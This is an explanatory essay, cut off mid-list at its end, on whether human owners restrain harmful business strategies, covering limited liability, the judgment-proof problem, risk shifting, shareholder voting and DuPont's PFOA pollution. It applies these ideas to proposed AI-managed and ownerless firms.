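# Do human owners restrain harmful business strategies, and what could replace them in fully autonomous firms?

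## What is the argument that owners keep firms in check?

The owners of a company put up its money and take whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Economists and lawyers often infer that owners restrain the company, because they have a reason to stop a reckless strategy if their money is the first to be lost in lawsuits or bankruptcy. The same reasoning leads to the objection that if artificial intelligence (AI) ran a company without people, nobody would mind such losses because there would be no human owner.

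The question became practical in 2026, when the head of a legal-software company and the Secretary of State of Delaware announced a draft law for companies managed by an AI agent (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Delaware lawmakers will probably take it up in January 2027 (WHYY, *‘Not putting brakes on’*). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also announced a bill that year for companies that need no employees, though they would still need a human administrator (CNA, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*).

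### The people in and around a firm

In a mid-sized chemical company whose shares trade on a stock exchange, the shareholders are what economists call the residual claimants, meaning they receive what is left of the firm's income and assets after all other claims are paid. Shareholders elect the directors and otherwise decide very little. The directors form a board, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the rest. Employees do the work, while managers run the business from day to day and know the most about it, including problems such as leaking valves.

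Creditors have a fixed claim on the company. A bank that lends it money does so by choice, and could have charged more interest, demanded security or refused. If the plant poisons the well of a family downstream, the law gives the family a claim for damages. That makes the family an involuntary creditor, someone to whom a firm owes money even though they never dealt with it.

Managers and directors make the decisions, while shareholders, lenders, employees and the family with the well bear much of the loss. Watson, in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, traces the split between boards and shareholders to 1657, when the board of the English East India Company took on a duty to serve the company's permanent capital fund instead of following shareholders' instructions. On her account, directors are not the shareholders' agents, which is hard to reconcile with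 the idea that owners steer the firm.

### Separate personality and limited liability

Separate legal personality means the law treats a company as a person distinct from its shareholders. The company owns property, signs contracts, and sues in its own name, and the family with the poisoned well sues the company rather than its shareholders. Limited liability means owners can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its remaining debts.

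Suppose the chemical company has assets worth $100 million and owes its bank $40 million, leaving the shareholders a stake worth $60 million. A leak then causes $300 million of harm, which raises the total claims on the company to $340 million. The shareholders lose their $60 million. If the bank and the victims rank equally, each collects about 29 cents on the dollar. If the bank holds security over the plant, it recovers its $40 million and the victims share the remaining $60 million, or 20 cents on the dollar. In both cases $240 million of claims goes unpaid, and the shareholders are not liable for it.

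Owners did not always have this protection. Scherer (2016) recounts in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* that in late antiquity and the Middle Ages, a company generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, and a successful plaintiff could pursue everything an owner had. People facing that risk rarely invested without substantial control over the business. Companies therefore had few owners and struggled to pay for large ventures, which became a serious problem with colonial trade and the Industrial Revolution. Limited liability let strangers invest in businesses they did not run without risking everything they owned, but it also gave them less reason to monitor those businesses.

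Limited liability does not always protect owners. After unusual misconduct by an owner, a court may set it aside and hold the owner liable for the company's debts, which lawyers call veil piercing. Shareholders are also still responsible for their own wrongdoing, so one who personally orders a crew to dump solvent in a river can be sued for it.

### Skin in the game

The general principle is much older than the company. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should have to bear some damage too. They cite the code of Hammurabi, some 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. They do not want the rule applied literally, and would accept a financial penalty instead. Their reasoning is that a builder knows more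 about the foundations than the client or the inspector, and can best hide cheap work there.

Skin in the game here means that the person who takes or controls a decision is exposed to the losses it may cause. Taleb and Sandis argue that this deters people from hiding risks and, over time, removes bad risk takers. Dangerous drivers can be hurt in the crashes they cause, so they eventually disappear from the road. But a forecaster who loses nothing when a forecast is wrong can go on misleading people for decades.

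Their main worry is tail risk, meaning losses that are very rare and very large. They model an operator, such as a fund manager, who receives a share γ of the profit in every good period, pays nothing in a bad one, and loses the position when the first bad period comes. Write p for the probability of a good period and G for the average profit in one. Over a long horizon the operator's expected pay is then approximately

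γ × G × p / (1 − p).

The size of the loss in the bad period appears nowhere in the formula. To see what follows, compare two strategies for an operator who keeps a tenth of the profits:

- A cautious strategy earns $10 million in nine periods out of ten and loses $50 million in the other. On average the investors gain $4 million a period before pay, and the operator can expect $9 million in total.
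- A strategy with a hidden disaster earns $10 million in 99 periods out of 100 and loses $2 billion in the other. On average the investors lose about $10 million a period, and the operator can expect $99 million in total.

The operator does eleven times better by choosing the strategy that ruins the investors. This incentive grows stronger if investors respond to a run of good results by giving the operator more money to manage. In Taleb and Sandis's table, where each period has a nine-in-ten chance of success, increasing the sums at stake by 20 percent a period multiplies the operator's expected reward roughly sixteenfold.

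This is a strong argument about incentives, but it supports the claim about owners less than its frequent use for that purpose suggests. Taleb and Sandis apply it to whoever makes the decisions, above all corporate managers. They note that between 2000 and 2010 investors in the American stock market lost up to $2 trillion, compared with holding cash or treasury bills, while managers collected more than $400 billion in pay. Those investors were the owners, and their losses did not restrain the managers. Passive shareholders are exposed to losses but do not control the firm's decisions, so their position falls short of skin in the game.

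Taleb and Sandis also call their rule necessary but "perhaps not sufficient". They concede that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies may take more risk as a result. The rule requires only "some damage", and they don't say how much would outweigh a tempting profit.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the case for relying on human owners runs as follows:

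1. The owner loses when the firm does harm.
2. That loss is large enough to outweigh what the owner gains from the harmful strategy.
3. The owner knows of the strategy.
4. The owner can change it.
5. A fully autonomous firm, whose business decisions are all made by AI without routine human participation, has nothing equivalent.

Steps 1 to 4 must all hold at once, because an owner who would lose everything but doesn't know what the firm is doing can't restrain it. They do all hold for some firms. A man who owns two trucks and has never formed a company may be tempted to skip a brake repair, but a crash could cost him the trucks and his house. He knows about the brakes and can have them fixed the same day. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in the chemical company is in a different position. A disaster would cost her a few dollars, and the maintenance cut that made it likelier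 may have earned her a few dollars first. She has never heard of the leaking valve and couldn't do anything about it if she had. An argument that is sound for the trucker may therefore be worthless for the teacher, even though both are owners.

Step 5 is a comparison, so a critic could dispute either side of it. The critic could argue that owners of ordinary firms restrain very little, so removing them would make little difference, or that AI-run firms would have a restraint of their own. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues the second. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and an order to pay damages would deprive it of both. On this view, a competent AI in charge of a company would take precautions even if it didn't care about the law itself.

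Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, is far less confident. He writes that regulators assume they can identify the people who decide and compel them to comply, but an organisation run by AI may have "no CEO to question". The two positions are compatible, because Arbel and his co-authors describe a restraint that works through a firm's assets, while Benedict worries that no person would have to answer for what the firm did.

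### Money, personal liability and conscience

Talk of owners' restraint usually runs together three things that can keep a person from doing harm through a firm.

The five steps mainly describe financial loss. Shareholders bear this loss when their shares fall in value, and limited liability caps it at what they invested.

Personal legal exposure means that individuals can face prosecution, fines, professional bans or damages for what they did or neglected to do. Limited liability does not cap it. It falls mostly on directors and managers, since they are the ones who act. It can include prison, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins observes in a note on Milei's plan that a company without humans cannot go to prison.

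Conscience and reputation can restrain people without a court. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* gives the popular version of this argument: the people who run companies must answer to themselves if not to the law, while an AI agent has "no such moral restrictions". Watson doubts that conscience does much inside a company. She cites the division of roles, the moral hazard of acting as part of a group, and the pressure on boards to maximise value, and concludes that replacing a human board with AI would neither raise nor lower the potential for harm. She bases this on the structure of company law and has not measured how boards behave, and a single director who refuses to sign would be a counterexample. Taleb and Sandis take a middle position, arguing that shame restrains people in small, local organisations but fades in large ones ("Spreadsheets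 do not make people feel shame"). They count reputation as skin in the game because a surgeon who blunders loses future income, but add that people often avoid the loss by shifting the blame.

These restraints do not always fall on the same person. The retired teacher faces only a small financial loss. A plant manager who owns no shares doesn't face even that, but if someone dies, she may face trial and has to live with the death. Managers like her probably provide some of the restraint that people credit to owners.

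### Autonomous firms with and without an owner

A fully autonomous firm may still have human owners, so the objection that "nobody is left who minds the loss" applies only to firms without them.

An AI-managed firm still has a human or corporate owner entitled to its profits. Arbel and his co-authors propose a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes another example, the "self-driving subsidiary", a narrow business that a parent company automates completely.

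An ownerless firm has no human who owns it, directly or indirectly. Such firms remain largely a legal construction. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) develops the idea from Bayern's argument that existing American law already lets people put an algorithm in control of a company. LoPucki's definition, however, requires that no human control the firm, and a company can have human owners without being under human control.

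The table compares both forms with three familiar ones. It gives the usual legal position and leaves out exceptions that vary by jurisdiction.

| Type of firm | Who decides | Who takes the profit | Who must pay for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The partners | The partners | The partnership, then the partners personally, without limit |
| Listed corporation | Managers, under a board that shareholders elect | Shareholders | The corporation, up to its assets; individuals for their own wrongdoing |
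| Wholly owned subsidiary | Its directors and managers, often on the parent's instructions | The parent company, and through it the parent's shareholders | The subsidiary, up to its assets; the parent for its own wrongdoing or after veil piercing |
| AI-managed firm | AI, within limits the owner sets | The human or corporate owner | The firm, up to its assets; the owner for its own wrongdoing or after veil piercing |
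| Ownerless firm | AI | No owner; profits stay in the firm or go where its rules send them | The firm, up to its assets |

The row for the AI-managed firm broadly matches the company in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which must have exactly one owner and must dissolve if it has none. Apart from who decides, that row is nearly the same as the one for the wholly owned subsidiary. In both, a distant owner takes the profit and risks only the investment, so if that arrangement is too lax for an AI-managed firm, it is also too lax for many ordinary corporate groups. The AI-managed firm lacks the subsidiary's human managers, who fear prosecution and may act on conscience. The ownerless firm also lacks human managers, and it has no investor whose money is at stake.

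## When does the prospect of loss make a firm careful?

Fear of loss restrains owners only if they expect to lose more than the harmful strategy earns them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out when this is the case using four quantities: the care a firm takes, the chance of an accident, the harm an accident would do, and the assets the firm could lose.

### What society wants and what the firm wants

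Write x for the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of care, and H for the harm. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it wants the level of care that minimises

x + p(x) × H.

At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Some risk remains because removing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

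Under strict liability, a firm owes damages for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. A firm rich enough to pay them in full would face the same sum as society and choose the same care. But a firm with assets A can't lose more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, making the harm larger changes nothing for the firm. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

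Such a person is judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause, so the threat of damages deters them less. Some writers reserve the term for people with no assets, but Shavell applies it to anyone who cannot pay in full. He points out that an oil spill or a drug with bad side effects could cause more harm than even a large company could pay for.

### A $100 million accident

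Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $100 million of harm. A better valve costs $1.5 million and cuts the chance of the accident from 4 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $3 million of expected harm, twice its price, so society is better off if the plant installs it. Whether the firm is also better off depends on how much the firm owns.

| Firm's assets | Expected damages with the old valve | Expected damages with the new valve | Saving | Does it buy the $1.5 million valve? |
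|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | No |
| $50 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Indifferent |
| $100 million | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million | Yes |

The threshold is $50 million, because 3 percent of $50 million is the price of the valve. Wealth beyond $100 million doesn't make the firm more careful, since the firm never owes more than the harm it causes. Even the firm with $20 million would buy the valve if it cost half a million. In Shavell's model, where firms choose how much care to take, those with very few assets take none, and above that point care rises with assets.

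A shortage of assets also leads firms to start businesses that shouldn't exist. Suppose the plant earns $2 million before counting accidents. Even with the new valve, it would cost society $2.5 million ($1.5 million for the valve and $1 million in expected harm), so it should stay closed. A firm with $20 million opens it anyway and keeps the old valve. It expects to pay $0.8 million in damages and make a $1.2 million profit, leaving victims with $3.2 million in expected harm that nobody will pay for. Shavell's own example is an electricity company that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

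A firm's care also depends somewhat on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the courts require the new valve, a firm that fits it owes nothing even when an accident happens. The valve then removes the whole 4 percent risk of having to pay, rather than three quarters of it as under strict liability, and the threshold falls to $37.5 million. This is why Shavell finds that a shortage of assets weakens care less under negligence than under strict liability. But a negligence rule doesn't keep a firm from running the plant that shouldn't have opened, because a careful firm doesn't pay for the accidents it still causes.

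Lawmakers could also require firms to hold more assets or carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out firms that ought to be operating but have few assets.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that somebody traces every accident to the firm that caused it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that scholars had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" interchangeably, and propose keeping the first for injurers nobody catches and the second for those who can't pay. Adding a probability q that the firm is caught turns its sum into

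x + q × p(x) × min(H, A).

If victims trace only half of all accidents to the firm responsible, the firm with $100 million saves just $1.5 million in expected damages and barely breaks even on the valve. If they trace fewer than half, no firm of any size buys it. More capital wouldn't change that, but courts could by awarding damages greater than the harm. The calculation also assumes that courts award full damages. If a court values a life or a river at half its worth, the incentive weakens as much as if victims traced only half of all accidents.

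Harm is harder to detect when it takes years to appear. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, American state law commonly lets claimants pursue shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, up to the amount those shareholders received from it. A cancer that appears twenty years after exposure to a chemical can fall well outside that period. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, adds that owners can take profits out of a hazardous business as it earns them, and that people inside an industry usually understand its risks before regulators do. Many tobacco company scientists believed by the 1950s that smoking was harmful, yet in 1999 the industry still publicly maintained that there was no scientific proof.

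A third assumption is that paying for care does not shrink A. Shavell makes it for convenience, treating care as effort rather than spending. A firm that pays cash for a valve has $1.5 million less to lose if the accident happens anyway, so its victims in effect bear part of the price. In the example, this lowers the threshold only from $50 million to $49.5 million. The assumption can matter more when comparing legal rules. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, the reverse of Shavell's ranking.

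The firm in the example also cares only about average outcomes, so it is indifferent to risk. An individual who fears ruin may take more care than the formula predicts. Hansmann and Kraakman consider indifference to risk a reasonable assumption for a parent company, which may own many unrelated businesses and whose shareholders can spread their money across many firms.

### Owners can shrink what they stand to lose

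Owners have a good deal of control over A, which we have treated as fixed so far. The chemical company described earlier had $100 million of assets and a $40 million bank loan, which left its shareholders $60 million to lose. The valve would save them three percent of that, or $1.8 million, so they want it. If the company then borrows another $20 million against the plant and pays it out as a dividend, the plant is as dangerous and as valuable as before, but the shareholders have only $40 million left in it. The valve would now save them only $1.2 million, so they no longer want it.

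The bank has little reason to object. As Hansmann and Kraakman explain, secured lenders collect before accident victims do, so a bank owed $60 million and secured on a plant worth $100 million expects to recover everything. That leaves $40 million for the victims, where there used to be $60 million. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability combined with these priority rules therefore favours borrowing over investing one's own money.

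Splitting the business has a similar effect. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries, and that Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. They also describe a taxi company deciding whether to add a cab. The company would bear only part of the cost if the new cab injured someone, which favors expanding. But people injured by the company's other cabs could seize the new one, and this reason to stay small is usually stronger.

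### Gambling with other people's money

Debt can also make owners prefer a bad gamble to a good investment, because the gains go to them and the losses fall largely on creditors or victims. Economists call this risk shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose very little of their own. They write that no lender would put $100 million into a firm whose owner had invested $10,000.

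Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debt of 90. It can choose a safe project worth 100, or a gamble with equal chances of ending at 130 or 50. The gamble is worth 90 on average, so it destroys value.

| | Owners receive | Lenders receive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Gamble succeeds | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Gamble fails | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gamble, on average | 20 | 70 | 90 |

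The owners double their expected return by choosing the worse project. In Jensen and Meckling's equation, the owners' gain equals the amount they take from the lenders minus the value the gamble destroys, which here is 20 − 10 = 10. Owners profit from a gamble that lowers the firm's value as long as they take more from the lenders than the gamble destroys.

They explain the pattern by treating shares as an option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. Once a firm has borrowed, its shareholders in effect have the right to buy it back from the lenders by repaying the debt. The shareholders use that right if the firm is worth more than the debt and walk away if it isn't. Wider swings in the firm's value make the right more valuable, because shareholders keep the gains but escape the worst losses.

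The temptation to gamble depends on how much the owners have left. With a debt of 40, they would get 60 from the safe project and an average of 50 from the gamble, so they would choose the safe project. In this example, they would switch to the gamble at a debt of 70. Firms close to failure therefore have the strongest reason to gamble, and they would also have the least left to pay anyone else after an accident.

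A lender who expects the gamble will pay only 70 for a promise to repay 90, so the owner bears the lost 10. Jensen and Meckling conclude that owners therefore have good reason to restrict themselves, for instance by accepting limits on dividends and further borrowing, or by paying for outside audits. These measures don't protect lenders completely. Jensen and Meckling argue that a contract that did would have to cover most of what the firm does, and that the lenders would almost have to manage the firm themselves.

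### Future profits pull the other way

The gamble looks less attractive if the owners expect the firm to keep earning money. Suppose its future profits are worth F to them and bankruptcy would end those profits. The safe project now gives the owners 10 + F. The gamble gives them 20 + F/2, because the firm survives only half the time. They prefer the safe project whenever F is greater than 20.

With only $20 million of assets to lose, the firm doesn't buy the valve, but if its owners would also forfeit $40 million of future profits, they have $60 million at stake and buy it. A software company with few buildings and many loyal customers may therefore be more careful than its balance sheet suggests. Future profits are less useful for compensating victims if an accident happens anyway. If the business can be sold as a going concern, the price goes towards their claims, but if its customers leave,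 victims can't collect anything for the lost profits.

Hansmann and Kraakman add that owners find it harder to escape liability by closing down when their business is worth more whole than in parts. Courts may hold whoever buys the whole business liable for harm it did earlier, so the owners may have to break it up and lose the extra value. Owners of a business worth no more than its separate machines lose nothing by breaking it up.

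Managers have their own reasons to keep a firm alive. Jensen and Meckling observe that if creditors can dismiss managers in bankruptcy, those who earn more than they could elsewhere, or whose skills suit only that firm, may avoid a gamble even when the owners would profit from it. *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives* (Grossman and Hart, 1982) studies how the threat of bankruptcy affects the quality of management.

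This counterforce is weakest in the firms that most need it. A company in decline has few future profits to protect, and one set up for a single venture may have none.

### Why the law limits owners' liability anyway

If limited liability weakens the incentive to take care, it needs a strong defence. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the best-known one. Without limited liability, a person who bought one share would put her house at risk. She would have to watch the managers closely, and also the other shareholders, because if they hid their money or sold their shares to poorer people, she would be liable for more of the company's debts. She would probably own shares in very few companies, since each one could ruin her.

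Limited liability removes these worries. Investors can spread their savings over many firms, and managers can attempt risky but worthwhile projects, such as a new product, without putting the investors' homes at risk. A share is also worth the same to a rich buyer as to a poor one, so it can trade at a single market price. That makes it easier for an outsider to buy a badly run company and replace its managers, and the threat of a takeover gives other managers a reason to run their firms well.

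Part of this defence is in tension with the claim that owners keep firms in check. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability makes passivity more rational for shareholders, and they count this as a benefit. They also argue that shareholders have better reason to watch the firm than lenders do, because shareholders lose their money first, but they expect large investors and would-be buyers to do most of the watching.

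Easterbrook and Fischel's answer to risk shifting depends on who the creditor is. Banks, suppliers, employees and customers are voluntary creditors, so they can charge a dangerous firm more. Even those who know little may get some protection from a union or a bondholders' trustee that negotiates for them. Easterbrook and Fischel see no uncompensated harm as long as the price reflects the risk, because the firm then pays for the risk in advance.

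The family with the poisoned well was an involuntary creditor, so it never had the chance to charge the firm for the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that limited liability is a real problem for such creditors, but they think critics exaggerate it because firms have reason to buy insurance. A manager can't diversify her career the way shareholders diversify their investments, so a firm can attract her for less pay if insurance makes bankruptcy less likely. The insurer then charges more for dangerous conduct, as a lender would. They concede that a firm facing very large losses may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra and keep little capital than to insure, and that insurance policies exclude very large losses.

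They also argue that the survival of limited liability is evidence in its favour. Lenders to small companies often demand a personal guarantee from the owner, so people can easily contract around the rule when it doesn't suit them. Lenders to large companies seldom do this, which is decent evidence that the rule suits lenders, but not that it suits accident victims, who had no opportunity to contract around it.

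Easterbrook and Fischel themselves find the case for limited liability weaker for companies with a few owners who also manage them, for subsidiaries, and for firms with unusually little capital. A sole owner doesn't need takeovers or a liquid market in shares. A parent company can set up a subsidiary with almost no money, keep the profits if it succeeds, and let it go bankrupt and start another if it fails. In their view, this explains why courts pierce the veil mostly in such cases, and more readily for accident victims than for lenders. An AI-managed firm with exactly one owner, as in the Delaware draft, resembles these companies, so limited liability would lack most of its benefits there too.

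Other scholars disagree about how far to take the distinction between creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability towards lenders and suppliers but find no persuasive reason to apply it to accident victims, even in large listed companies. They admit that the evidence doesn't settle the question and that even unlimited liability ends when the shareholder goes bankrupt. Carney (1998), in *Limited Liability*, is more cautious, noting that lenders who restrain a firm to protect themselves may also protect its neighbours, and that scattered shareholders might monitor the firm poorly even if they were liable for all its debts. The few historical changes in owners' liability offer some evidence on that last point.

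Nobody knows how much harm is at stake. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* cites an estimate that the risks firms pass to others through limited liability cost the American economy 20 percent of its output. That seems too high, because Simkovic puts all known harms to outsiders from economic activity at 5 to 20 percent of output a year, and many of them, such as pollution that no law penalises, would occur under any liability rule.

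### The formula applies to an AI-run firm too

The firm's calculation includes the cost of care, the chance and size of the harm, the firm's assets and the chance of getting caught. None of these depends on whether a human owns or runs the firm. An AI-run firm with $20 million in assets would leave the old valve in place for the same reason a human-run firm would. With $100 million, it would buy the new one, provided the AI treats losing the money as a cost. Whether real AI systems do that is an empirical question.

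How the condition is met depends on whether the firm has an owner. In an ownerless firm, the AI has to value the firm's assets as a means to its goals. In an AI-managed firm with an owner, the investment belongs to someone else, so either the AI has to give weight to the owner's loss or the owner has to step in. Listed companies have the same difficulty with human managers.

One of Shavell's remedies, the threat of prison, does need a human being. He suggests that it may bring care from people who would be careless if they stood to lose only their assets. In the firm with $20 million, the plant manager would serve the sentence while the company paid for the valve, so even a small chance of prison could persuade her to order a valve that the owners would rather do without.

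## Do shareholders stop harmful strategies that would pay?

The calculations so far treated the firm as a single decision-maker that weighs its own losses, but a listed company is not one. In the classic account of why, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that as shares in large American companies spread among many small holders, control passed to managers who owned little of the business. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control.

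The separation matters most when a harmful strategy is profitable, because managers have their own reasons to drop one that loses money. If a strategy makes money and the damage falls on outsiders, owners will stop it only if they know about it, have the power to stop it, and are willing to give up the profit.

### What a small shareholder loses, learns and can do

Suppose the retired teacher has $200 in the chemical company through an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list. She would lose the $200 if a disaster wiped out the company, and gain $2 if skipping the new valve raised the share price by 1 percent. Neither sum would justify spending an evening reading the company's safety records, even if she could get them. If she found out about the valve, she would have to pay for a campaign to persuade the other shareholders, who would get nearly all of any benefit.

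The fund's managers vote on her behalf and can ask the company questions, but they may not know what she wants. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted by the journalist Daniela Blei, says investors struggle to communicate their preferences to companies because institutions such as BlackRock own most stocks.

Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, argues that company law lets shareholders stay "rationally passive" because directors and managers must act in shareholders' interests. This duty protects the teacher's $200 but not the family downstream, since loyalty to shareholders gives a director no reason to refuse a harmful strategy that is profitable.

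### Shareholders who would give up profit

A small stake also has an advantage, because its holder loses very little when the company gives up profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company should usually make as much money as it can within the law and ethical custom, and that owners who want to do good can then spend their own share. Hart and Zingales (2017) reply in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that profit and damage often come from the same act. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more if Walmart stops selling high-capacity magazines than if they donate the profits to gun-control campaigns.

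In their model, each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on damage to other people. Write C for the profit a company gives up by choosing a clean method, and D for the damage it avoids. A shareholder with a vote on the matter chooses the clean method if

λ > C / D.

If a clean method costs $50 million in profit and prevents $60 million of damage, a shareholder votes for it only if she values a dollar of harm to others at more than 83 cents of her own money. The size of her stake does not affect her vote, because Hart and Zingales assume she feels responsible only for a share of the damage equal to her share of the company.

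Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, drop that assumption. Their shareholder compares the whole net benefit to society with her own part of the cost. If she owns a fraction s of the company, she votes for the clean method when

λ × (D − C) > s × C.

A shareholder with a millionth of the shares loses $50 if the firm uses the clean method, while society gains $10 million. She therefore votes for it as long as λ, the weight she puts on society's gain, is above 0.000005. The paper concludes that voting gives society the best outcome whenever most investors are even slightly socially responsible.

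The optimistic result therefore depends heavily on how people feel about damage done by a company they only partly own. In 2017 Hart and Zingales had tied a shareholder's responsibility to the size of her stake, to keep concern for society from outweighing a small shareholder's interest in profit. Broccardo and colleagues cite field experiments in which investors chose responsible investments despite lower expected returns. Those experiments suggest that many people have a positive λ, but they don't show whether a small shareholder weighs all of the damage or only her share of it.

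Broccardo and colleagues also assume that the vote is binding and that everyone knows how much damage the company does. They accept that a small investor would not pay to put a proposal to a vote, but suggest that mutual funds could do so to attract customers who care about the environment.

Selling the shares in protest does less to stop a harmful strategy. Investors without scruples buy them at a slightly lower price, and the company continues as before. A review cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that divestment had little or no effect on the prices of publicly traded shares beyond the very short term.

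### When one company harms another

Some writers argue that even entirely selfish investors would restrain companies if their holdings were diversified. An index fund owns part of nearly every large listed company, so it bears some of the loss when one harms another. Suppose the chemical company saves $10 million by discharging waste that costs listed fisheries and water companies $15 million. An investor who owns the same fraction of all of them loses money overall and would prefer the chemical company to stop.

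If the same $15 million of harm falls on families with wells, the investor's portfolio gains $10 million. Broccardo and colleagues don't dispute the argument, but they leave it out of their model because they want to explain restraint towards people who own no shares. Poisoned neighbours need that restraint most, because investors' portfolios don't reflect the harm to their health and lives. Wide ownership can also create harm. Hart and Zingales point out that managers who maximise the combined value of competing companies may exploit their joint monopoly power without needing to agree on prices.

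### Votes and takeovers in practice

Shareholders are sometimes willing to vote for more than profit. According to Broccardo and colleagues, 20 percent of environmental and social shareholder proposals won majority support in the 2021 voting season, up from 3 percent in 2016. Hart and Zingales observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that some shareholders were pressing companies to take steps that might lower the companies' market value. But support for environmental and social proposals fell after 2021. Most shareholder proposals at American companies are also advisory, so a board can decline to act on one that wins.

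American rules have long kept many such questions off shareholder ballots. In 1945 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, held that general political, social and economic matters were not proper subjects for shareholders. Hart and Zingales recount that a federal court in 1951 let the Greyhound bus company exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses. In 1954 the SEC allowed companies to exclude "ordinary business" matters, and in the late 1970s it made an exception for issues with significant policy implications.

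The rules on shareholders tightened again in 2025. In *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M*, issued that February, SEC staff withdrew 2021 guidance that had made it harder for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on social issues. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also restricted shareholders' right to inspect company records. Inspection is one of the few ways an outside owner can learn what managers knew, and pension funds have used it after corporate disasters. After two 737 Max crashes, for example, Boeing's shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents about how the company had handled safety.

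Takeovers can push companies to cause harm. Easterbrook and Fischel valued the threat of a takeover because it disciplines bad managers, but takeovers also threaten managers who give up profit to avoid harming the neighbours. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays clean and $150 million if it pollutes. A bidder offers to buy the shares at a price that values the company at $120 million, and announces that anyone who holds out will later get less. Each small shareholder knows her decision won't determine the result, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the pollution. The bidder then has the company pollute and makes $30 million.

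A buyer can profit by taking over a clean company and letting it pollute, but nobody has the same incentive to clean up a polluting one. Someone who paid $150 million for a polluting company, for example, might own a business worth only $100 million after cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and predict that public companies will give much less weight than private ones to the damage they do to others.

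Hart and Zingales add that the drift is probably weaker than it was. Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to pay holdouts much less than shareholders who sell, and boards now have defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. The remaining drift comes from a belief among directors that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, cited such a duty after Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law, because he could have refused to raise the price by arguing that the increase would ruin the company's reputation.

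### DuPont and the water supply

Zingales also co-wrote one of the most detailed studies of a harmful strategy that owners did not stop. The chemical company DuPont used PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that later came out in lawsuits.

By 1984 DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and accumulated in human blood. That year employees quietly collected local tap water and found PFOA in it. In May the heads of nine business units met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

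The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value these costs at $18.8 million in 1984 money and the harm at $369 million. They deliberately kept the harm estimate low by counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaving out environmental damage. By these estimates, each dollar spent on the incinerator could have prevented up to about $20 of harm.

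For the company the calculation was different. Shapira and Zingales write B for what the company gains by not cleaning up, π for the chance that someone detects the pollution and makes it pay, L for the legal cost and R for the lost business if that happens. Polluting pays when

B > π × (L + R).

Here B is the $18.8 million that DuPont saved. The company's known legal costs between 1997 and 2017 exceeded $1.1 billion, but most came decades after the decision. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time, those costs were worth only about $100 million in 1984. If R is zero, polluting pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 19 percent.

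Shapira and Zingales think the chance looked lower than that, because DuPont's eventual defeat required several unlikely events:

- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' case, and his firm could afford to fund it for years.
- DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realising that the company's servers kept them.
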